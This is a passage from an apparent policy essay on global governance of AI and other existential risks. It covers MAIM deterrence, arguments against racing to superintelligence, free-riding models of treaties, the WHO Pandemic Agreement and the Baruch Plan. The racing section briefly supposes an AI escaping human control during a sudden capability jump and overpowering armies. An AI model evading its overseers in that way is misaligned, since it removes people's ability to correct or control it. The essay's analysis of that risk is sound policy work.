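Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations" because each state would act to protect itself. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so its competitors have a reason to stop it either way. They argue that sabotage is fairly easy, since large data centres are visible from space and very costly to bury. A treaty to pause AI would require states to give up capabilities that their armies want, with no reliable way to check compliance. Under MAIM, the punishment comes from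 a rival that wants to inflict it, and no Security Council veto can prevent it.

Keeping the standoff stable would take more organisation than this suggests. They recommend an understanding not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear attack. They also suggest an agreed escalation ladder, inspections, and joint off-switches. The inspectors could be AI programs that report only whether a site is building a forbidden model. Much of this is arms control, and the threat of sabotage gets governments to negotiate. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will end in slow development under multilateral supervision.

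Critics doubt that the threat would work because a dangerous step in AI research, unlike a nuclear missile launch, may look like ordinary computing. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so there may be no obvious moment to strike as AI moves from assisting researchers to replacing them. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that MAIM needs clearer and earlier red lines.

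Sabotage might also fail to stop a project, since a developer whose training run fails can start again. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney critique the strategy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Missiles would do more damage, but the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on the risks of preventive attack, find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

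The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation, so a state that does nothing is safe, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate that may be wrong.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence. They call it promising because it slows both sides, but doubt that it could stop progress permanently. If companies made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence might therefore discourage an open, government-run crash programme, but it looks much less useful against companies that get a little closer to superintelligence with each commercial model.

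### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence, but argue that they are reasons against it. Racing makes sense, they say, only if the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Under those conditions, a race would threaten the survival of the states that ran it.

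1. War. A decisive advantage means being able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. The leader could avoid this if the rival hadn't noticed the danger, but then there would be no race to win. It could keep the project secret, but the data centres are too big to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.
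2. Loss of control. Other states could catch up with gradual progress or interfere with it, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. That is when methods of control are most likely to fail, and the system that escaped would be able to defeat armies.
3. Tyranny at home. The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's courts and legislature as easily as a foreign army. A race fought to defend democracy could end it.

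They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, which is the only reading of their payoff table that fits their description. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever the rival has more than a 1/9 chance of holding back too, compared with 1/2 in the previous section's example, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

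A government can accept that all three dangers are real and still race. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that stopping leaves a 20% chance that China builds it. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut China's chance to 5% would reverse the decision, but one that left it at 20% would not. So the argument depends on whether restraint by one side restrains the other, and therefore on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because data centres are easy to see, though they concede that it would get harder if developers could train such systems at smaller or scattered sites.

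The trust dilemma may also assume the wrong payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models it as only one of four possible outcomes. In another, preemption, both states race even though they know it may end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. Preemption is most likely when the two are nearly level.

A simplified version shows when a state should prefer racing to a joint pause. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. Suppose also that a state racing alone always wins the race, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2.3. Human extinction is surely more than 2.3 times as bad as winning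 is good, so both states should want a joint pause. But if a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, racing is worth 0.99 − 0.01*C*, and it should prefer a pause only if a catastrophe is more than 49 times as bad as a win is good.

The case against racing is strong against someone like Aschenbrenner, who believes in both the prize and the danger. It is much weaker against a government that believes only in the prize, and Trump's speeches put him close to that position. Roussel and colleagues admit that the prospects for a moratorium look limited today, but think they are improving as experts and the public become more worried. One of those colleagues is Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban.

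Katzke and Futerman also allow for ordinary competition. A country can try to lead in chips, medicine or military software without racing to superintelligence, and they say this describes mainstream American policy better than a new Manhattan Project does.

### A body founded by the winner

On this view, a global body would come only after the competition is won, if at all. The winner would set it up from a position of strength, as the United States did when it led the founding of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank around the end of the Second World War. At the time, the United States made perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods and was, or was about to become, the only country with atomic bombs.

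That history is less encouraging than it first appears. The United States and its allies had defeated Germany and Japan, but those allies included the Soviet Union, America's coming rival, which joined the UN with a veto. The American monopoly on atomic weapons is a closer parallel to a lead in AI, and it was not enough to create a global body. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Superintelligence might give a more decisive lead, but the rest of the world would then be submitting to the winner's rules, without strong buy-in.

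The winner might not want an institution that limited it, either. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that leading states accept limits after major wars because they know their advantage will fade and want other states to consent to an order that will outlast it. A state with a permanent advantage wouldn't have that reason to accept limits.

The competition itself carries risks before anyone wins. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* examines seven ways this rivalry could affect global catastrophic risk, involving war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technology. It concludes that fiercer competition probably raises the risk through most of them, though the size of the effects, and sometimes their direction, is very uncertain.

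China also has to decide now whether to believe that a victorious America would be generous. If China doesn't believe it, the promise of fair terms later gives it no reason to slow down. Washington could make the promise more believable by accepting limits before it wins, but this would require some of the binding commitments it wants to postpone.

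## Why states withhold strong consent

The governments bound by a lasting limit on dangerous work have to accept it, whoever proposes it. There are two explanations for why they haven't, each with different remedies. Leaders may not yet see the danger, in which case scientific panels, forecasts and briefings could persuade them. Or refusing may be rational even for a leader who sees the danger, because a country that takes no precautions still benefits from those other countries take. Better information would do little to change that, so supporters of a global body would need penalties, payments or a different kind of treaty.

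*What if states don't listen?*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, gives four reasons why states fail to act. They may not understand a problem, may lack the means to solve it, may have too little incentive, or may refuse. The essay argues that people who work on existential risk have almost ignored refusal, and that many of the policies they propose can't work unless states give up some sovereignty.

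### Sovereignty

A sovereign state is subject to no higher authority on its own territory, and a strong global body would be one. Kohler's proposed treaty, in The Regulatory Review, shows how much a government might have to give up. A qualified majority of experts or member states would decide which existential risks were urgent. Each member would have to act against those risks at home and ask for help if it couldn't cope, and the others could compel a member that refused. Kohler concedes that the last two provisions conflict with the established order of international agreements.

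States sometimes accept outside rulings. According to the essay on the effective altruists' forum, the United States has lost nearly half of its cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and China a third, and countries generally respect the rulings. But the WTO's appeals court has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States blocks appointments. A great power can therefore consent to binding rulings for decades and then withdraw that consent. In return for accepting rulings, WTO members also get access to one another's markets, which a body that mainly forbids things could not offer.

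A leader who doubts the danger and a leader who wants other states to bear the burden would both raise sovereignty objections, so those objections aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Uneven burdens

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty limiting rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. Some senators doubted that climate change was serious, but others who took it very seriously voted the same way because they objected to how the treaty would divide the costs. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol that December without limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

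Poorer countries have refused on similar grounds. Between 2005 and 2007 Indonesia had 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, more than any other country, and 81% of the patients died. Its government stopped sharing virus samples with foreign laboratories after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, because it expected that Indonesians couldn't afford the vaccine. The refusal put the whole region at risk, but the government was trying to get a fairer share of the benefits.

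When a text needs everyone's agreement, states can also reject it for being too weak. The National's *Climate talks collapse without deal at Cop31 in Turkey* (2026) reports that the UN climate summit in November ended without a headline deal, for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. European countries and Pacific islands were among those that found the final draft too weak, as it didn't mention fossil fuels or specify any sums of money. Countries that fear a treaty's burdens can weaken it until the countries that want it most see no reason to sign.

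### Disputed probabilities

Well-informed people disagree widely about the size of existential risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, to estimate it. The typical specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the typical superforecaster at 1% (Karger et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups spent months reading and answering each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

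If a set of AI measures were worth eight times its cost on the specialists' estimate of the risk, it would only about break even on the superforecasters' estimate. So a government that trusts the lower estimate can be well informed and still refuse to pay. But it may trust that estimate because it doesn't want to pay, which makes sincere doubt hard to distinguish from reluctance to spend. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a better guide to how much experts disagree than to the risk today.

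### Short terms of office

On the estimates Shulman and Thornley use, the chance of a catastrophe during a four-year presidency is only about 0.7%. Leaders who prepare for one bear the burden while in office and will probably never see the benefit. Voters also give them little reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

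Short electoral horizons explain why governments prepare too little at home better than they explain why governments refuse to be bound abroad. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and Vladimir Putin has dominated Russia since 2000, yet neither government has been noticeably keener on strong international bodies than democracies with frequent elections.

### Domestic ratification

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. In 1999 the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, which left the treaty far short of two thirds. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can easily leave it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump has withdrawn again.

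Ratification is much easier in Canada. Rebel News, a right-wing outlet suspicious of the WHO, complains in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that a signed treaty only has to sit in the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before the cabinet decides whether to ratify it. Domestic ratification therefore can't explain refusals in every country, but it is a major obstacle in the United States, which does the most advanced AI development.

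### Barrett's model of free-riding

Free-riding could stop states from cooperating even if they agreed about the danger, shared the costs equally and never held elections. *A Theory of International Cooperation*, a 1998 paper by the economist Scott Barrett, models how much cooperation is possible despite free-riding. It starts from the fact that international custom requires states to keep the treaties they join but doesn't require them to join any. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

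Suppose each of ten equal states can give up 3.5 units of benefit to take a precaution that gives every state, including itself, 1 unit. If *m* states take the precaution, each of them gets *m* − 3.5, and each of the others gets *m*.

1. A state that acts alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so none does.
2. A group that decides together counts the benefits to all its members. Three states would still lose 0.5 each, but four would gain 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. The six outsiders would get 4 each without paying.
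3. The group of four holds. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5.
4. A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it gets 4 by staying out. If it did join, it would soon leave, because the other four would keep paying without it.
5. If all ten paid, each would get 6.5. But a state that left would get 9, because the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by continuing. They could threaten to stop, but the threat isn't credible because carrying it out would cost them 5.5 each.

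In total the ten states get 26, or 40% of the 65 they would get if everyone paid.

Convincing leaders that the danger is greater can make the group smaller. The table keeps the cost of the precaution at 3.5 and varies the benefit that states expect from it.

| Benefit of one precaution to each state | States that pay | Each payer gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all ten paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
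| 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 10, each acting alone | 36.5 | – | 36.5 |

A treaty can attract nine states when cooperation is barely worthwhile but only two when it is worth far more, because two are then enough to benefit from contributing. Barrett finds that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among some 200 countries only when the total gains are small. If the danger looks great enough, every state acts without a treaty. The United States may already have reason to take Shulman and Thornley's cheap measures against nuclear war and AI disasters on its own. The leading countries are less likely to have reason to limit the training of the largest AI models on their own, since they would give up a great deal, including some of their position against their rivals.

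This is the best argument that refusal is rational, but it assumes that the benefits of each state's precautions add up. With some dangers, a single careless state can undo everyone else's work. Suppose each state gets a benefit of 10 if all ten take precautions, and nothing if even one doesn't. If all ten do, each nets 6.5, and a state that left would get 0, so the treaty holds without penalties. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) calls these weakest-link problems and gives the example of smallpox, which the world could eradicate only by stopping it in every country.

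An engineered pathogen that could kill nearly everyone and an AI system nobody can control both look like weakest-link problems. If they are, a government would refuse to join only if it doubted the danger or doubted that the others would join. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the view that refusal is rational in the case of climate change, where every country's emissions count, than in the case of the worst laboratory accident.

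### How penalties and payments change the result

Suppose every state that doesn't pay suffers a penalty of 3. A state that left the group of ten would get 9 − 3 = 6, less than the 6.5 it gets by staying, so full cooperation holds. Any penalty above 2.5 would be enough, because without a penalty a state gains 2.5 by leaving, which is the payment it saves minus the benefit it loses from its own precaution.

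A trade penalty is harder to establish because it depends on how many countries impose it. Suppose an outsider loses 0.4 for every member that stops trading with it, and ignore the members' own losses. With four members, an outsider gets 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, which is still better than the 1.5 it would get by joining. With seven members, it gets 7 − 2.8 = 4.2, while joining would bring 4.5. Every remaining state then wants to join, so the difficulty is getting from four members to seven. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) describes the same tipping effect, in which each state prefers to join a treaty with trade sanctions if enough others have joined.

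Negotiators can delay a treaty's entry into force until enough states have ratified it, so that no state is bound while membership is small. The Montreal Protocol combined a trade ban with a clause of this kind, which required ratification by at least eleven states accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Trade penalties hurt the United States and China less than other states, so more states would have to join before either found it worthwhile, and a treaty might never attract that many.

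Paying states to join helps less. If the four members offered a fifth state 2.6 to join, it would get 1.5 + 2.6 = 4.1, slightly more than by staying out. Each of the four would gain 1 from the new precaution and pay 0.65, leaving it with 0.85 instead of 0.5. But any of the four could then leave and get 4, because the four states still in would find it worthwhile to continue. Barrett concludes that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. If four states could somehow bind themselves to stay, they could pay all the others to join and end up with about 2.75 each. But the other six would get about 9 each, so every state would rather be one of the six.

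Payments from rich countries can bring a poor country into a treaty that it would otherwise lose by joining. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries cover developing countries' costs, but Barrett argues that this mainly replaced the problem of getting developing countries to join with the problem of making rich countries pay.

Barrett thinks cheating adds little to the problem of states leaving a treaty, because the most that members can do to a cheat is treat it as if it had left. A treaty that deters states from leaving therefore also deters them from cheating. The Kyoto Protocol had no such deterrent, and in 2011 Canada, which was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, withdrew. States generally comply with treaties, but this is less encouraging than it looks, because they may mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

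### Why states prefer the bodies they already have

Governments may also refuse a new body because they prefer options that take less effort. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal studied how governments and firms have chosen institutions for world trade since the nineteenth century. They found that states first use an existing body if it is good enough, and select the one that suits them best if there are several. If none is good enough, they try to change an existing body's rules, and they create a new one only when that fails.

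Jupille and colleagues argue that officials have little time and can't predict how a new institution will behave, so they settle for something acceptable instead of looking for the best design. Governments do sometimes create new bodies. The Mixed Courts of Egypt, which opened in 1876 to hear commercial disputes between people of different nationalities, were one of the first international courts of their kind. But even the WTO, founded in 1995, took over the trade rules that governments had been using since the 1940s.

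Jupille and colleagues draw their evidence from commerce, where delay causes financial losses rather than deaths, so it may not fully apply to existential risk. Still, their finding fits what governments have done about AI. The new panel and dialogue are part of the UN, and France responded to the Finnish and Norwegian proposal by promoting its own Paris Call. If Jupille and colleagues are right, a government that refuses a global body may see the danger but want to try easier options first.

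### From an automatic response to existing authorities

In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for crises that no single agency could handle, such as a severe biological attack or a technology that had gone badly wrong. When a crisis was large enough, the UN would automatically bring together governments, its own agencies and other organisations that could help, but the platform would not be a permanent body.

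In a 2023 policy brief, Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform, so that he wouldn't have to wait for governments to negotiate during an emergency. He would consult governments before convening it, and the platform could not order states to do anything. On the scale of authority in the first section, this was only hosting talks, and states would give up only the power to stop the talks from starting.

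Governments refused to endorse emergency platforms in the Pact for the Future, the agreement they negotiated for a UN summit in September 2024. Early drafts asked the Secretary-General to write procedures for convening the platforms. The final text doesn't mention them. It asks him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. It also states that an armed conflict is not by itself such a shock.

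Russia objected even to this, and tried at the last moment to add a sentence barring the UN from intervening in countries' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote.

Free-riding doesn't explain this case well, because the platform would have cost almost nothing. Governments that were unwilling to give up a little authority for a much faster response either didn't think a catastrophe was likely or worried about the precedent of letting the Secretary-General act without their permission. The second motive would be a serious problem for the institution Ord proposes, which would have to act in emergencies nobody had foreseen.

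### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement started with better prospects, because every government had just lived through a pandemic. In May 2021 an independent panel that WHO members had asked to review the response to Covid-19 recommended letting the WHO publish news of an outbreak without the government's approval and enter affected sites at short notice. Those powers would have put the WHO at "inspecting" on the scale of authority. Governments began negotiating an agreement in December 2021.

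The text that WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025 contains no such powers (WHO, 2025). The preamble also changed in the states' favour. An October 2023 draft described the WHO as "fundamental to strengthening pandemic prevention", while the final version describes states that way. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives the organisation "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The article specifically rules out forcing countries to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns.

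The other clauses also leave states largely free:

- The committee that will oversee implementation has to be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations.
- Disputes go to arbitration only if the countries involved agree in writing.
- Countries can attach reservations that don't defeat the agreement's purpose.
- A country can give notice to leave after two years, and is out a year later.

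The strongest duties fall on drug companies that choose to take part. Under contracts with the WHO, they would give it rapid access in a pandemic to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, donating at least half of that and supplying the rest at affordable prices. Much as Jupille and colleagues would expect, governments gave the administration to the WHO's secretariat and the financing to a mechanism they had already set up under the International Health Regulations.

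Slovakia insisted on a committee vote the day before the Pandemic Agreement passed, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The committee voted 124 to none in favour, with Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia abstaining. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that their reasons ranged from a lack of consensus to concerns about sovereignty, even though Article 22 was already in the text. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving the WHO, did not take part in the vote. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and Argentina has also said it will leave.

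No country has yet joined the WHO pandemic agreement, because it can't open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. They met again in November, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they claimed significant progress and scheduled three more rounds before May 2027. Once the annex is finished, sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

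Talks on the annex are stuck over who gives what, and in what order. Developed countries want researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports the objection that poorer countries would hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep the pathogens and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

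These countries know what a pandemic does. Their dispute is strong evidence that understanding a danger isn't enough to produce consent when the two sides disagree about how to share the gains. But the dispute concerns ordinary pandemics, and rich countries that expect to make their own vaccines may think they can cope with another Covid-19. A pathogen that threatened to kill most people everywhere would give them more reason to compromise.

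### Whether treaties work without enforcement

Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties' effects for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly failed to.

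In a comparison of treaty design features, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could choose that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Reporting requirements, on which the Pandemic Agreement mostly relies, didn't show the same promise. This fits Barrett's model, in which penalties make large groups stable.

The comparison can't prove that enforcement causes success, because states choose whether to accept it and may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Comparing members with non-members can also miss a treaty's effect if the treaty changes how everyone behaves, as the taboo on biological weapons may have done. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and changing norms than through long legal processes. Still, the review gives governments good reason to doubt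 that a global body without enforcement would be worth the trouble.

### What voters would accept

Polls suggest that the public is more willing to share power than governments are. In 2025 Focaldata surveyed about 36,000 people in 34 countries for the Rockefeller Foundation. Some 55% wanted their country to cooperate on global challenges even if it had to compromise on some national interests, and 75% did if there was proof that cooperation solved the problem.

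In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli ran a survey experiment in 17 countries about a much stronger institution, a world government. They gave respondents different descriptions of it. When it was described as democratic and limited to global issues, majorities supported it in every country except the United States.

These answers are weak evidence of support, since respondents didn't have to accept higher prices, foreign inspectors or the loss of a particular industry. The polls are also a poor guide to how people vote, because few elections are about global institutions. But the results make it harder for most leaders to claim that their citizens would never accept a strong body. The American result matters more than the others, because two thirds of the Senate would have to agree.

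### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Conditional offers would be the most useful evidence of why states withhold strong consent. A government could announce that it would admit inspectors to its AI companies once the United States, China and a stated number of other countries had agreed to do the same. Other countries could not free-ride on this offer, because the government would admit no inspectors until they had agreed to admit them too. A government that sees the danger but fears being exploited should therefore be willing to make the offer, and one that refuses probably doubts the danger or objects to outside authority in principle. The states that signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement could make such offers at the next Global Dialogue.

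Another way to test whether free-riding or ignorance keeps countries out is to look at what makes them join. If they joined after Europe made market access depend on safety rules, without learning anything new about the danger, free-riding was probably what held them back. Ignorance is the better explanation if they joined after their own officials had studied new evidence, without expecting a penalty.

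The evidence so far favours rational refusal, though not decisively. Britain and France are well informed, yet like the United States and China they did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian statement at its launch. All four have leading AI laboratories, and most of the countries that did sign have much less to lose from limits on AI. But Trump's dismissal of existential risk fits the other explanation, that states refuse because they are badly informed. The United States has so much of the world's computing power that a change of mind in the White House might matter more than any penalty other states could impose.

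## Does rivalry between great powers rule out a strong institution?

Free-riding would make a strong institution hard to build even among friendly states. Rivals have an extra reason to refuse, because an agreement might leave either one weaker than the other. The 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under a powerful global body failed largely for this reason. Yet during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union joined a nuclear inspectorate, helped to wipe out smallpox and banned biological weapons. Rivalry doesn't prevent every agreement, and the terms of those that worked help to show which kinds it does prevent.

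### How rivalry adds to the ordinary obstacles

The states in Barrett's model care only about their own gains. A rival also cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with the other side. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote the value a state places on an agreement as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much it minds the rival gaining more.

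Suppose a cap on training the largest AI models is worth 10 in safety to both the United States and China. The United States would give up 6, because it has a lead to lose, and China would give up 2, so their net gains would be 4 and 8. Suppose also that Washington values the cap at its own gain minus k times the gap between the two gains. If k is 0.5, Washington values the cap at 4 − (0.5 × 4) = 2 and accepts it. If k is 2, it values the cap at 4 − (2 × 4) = −4 and refuses, although the cap would make the United States better off.

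If the danger were greater, the cap might be worth 20 in safety to each country. Washington would then gain 14 and China 18. The gap would still be 4, so Washington would accept even with k at 2, because 14 − (2 × 4) = 6. A danger that threatens both sides equally therefore makes relative gains matter less, and human extinction is the extreme case. But the leading country has to believe in the danger. If Washington thought the cap was worth only 5 in safety, it would refuse however much China gained.

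The United States has sometimes treated its technological lead over China as a goal in itself. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country could no longer aim to stay just a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A government with that aim puts a lot of weight on its position relative to its rival (a high k), and will dislike any institution that would hold both countries at the same level.

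Cheating is also more frightening between rivals. If one member of a climate treaty cheats, the others lose a little of the benefit, but a state whose rival secretly builds a new weapon may be at that rival's mercy. Each side therefore wants inspections thorough enough to catch cheating early, but such inspections may also show an enemy where to strike. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that often no level of inspection is both thorough enough to reassure one side and limited enough to be safe for the other.

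Governments have reason to worry that inspections could help their rivals. In January 1999 US officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover among UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. The register of AI chips in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would raise the same problem for China, since the United States could use it to find Chinese data centres holding chips that got round American export controls.

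### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The UN had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Stalin's agreement, to propose ways of controlling the technology. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed a control scheme to the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed American proposal of the period.

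The consultants didn't believe that inspectors alone could police national atomic industries. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. This would make cheating easier to recognise, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. Countries could still operate power reactors under licence. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

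President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to negotiate. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the consultants had left out enforcement because they didn't want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on it. He presented his version on 14 June 1946 in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. States would agree in advance on penalties for holding a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The plan thus covered every level on the first section's scale of authority, up to enforcement.

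Baruch also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He thought punishment had to be quick, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, a veto could not stop the others from responding however they liked, including by going to war. They were probably right, but Baruch had told Americans so often that the veto issue was crucial that he had little room to compromise.

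The Soviet government had its own reason to keep the veto, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

The order of the steps was a harder problem. Baruch's Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn a great deal in the early stages and then stop before it had given up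 much.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order on 19 June. Under his proposal, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish offenders under its own law, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. Either order left one side exposed at first, and neither government trusted the other enough to accept that.

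The Soviet position moved a little. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. At the end of December, ten of the Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, so it went no further. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, which didn't break the deadlock.

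By mid-1946, neither the Soviet nor the American government expected their talks on international control of atomic energy to succeed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American administration had by then lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

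Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policy would have been enough. Success would have required something like a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, two sides with equal forces, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. The plan asked Stalin to accept a ban on learning how to make a bomb, while the Americans would still have known how after dismantling theirs. He would also have seen any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington as a threat to his regime.

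Some of their lessons apply to a global body today. A frightening new technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy within months, but the support is fragile because people have different reasons for it. Baruch's team wanted international control only if the United States made no substantial compromise. Domestic politics also hindered the plan. Truman chose Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it, and the scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law.

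Negotiating also carried risks. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, so revealing the size of its stockpile could have weakened its position. The alternatives to control could be violent. Several American generals, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

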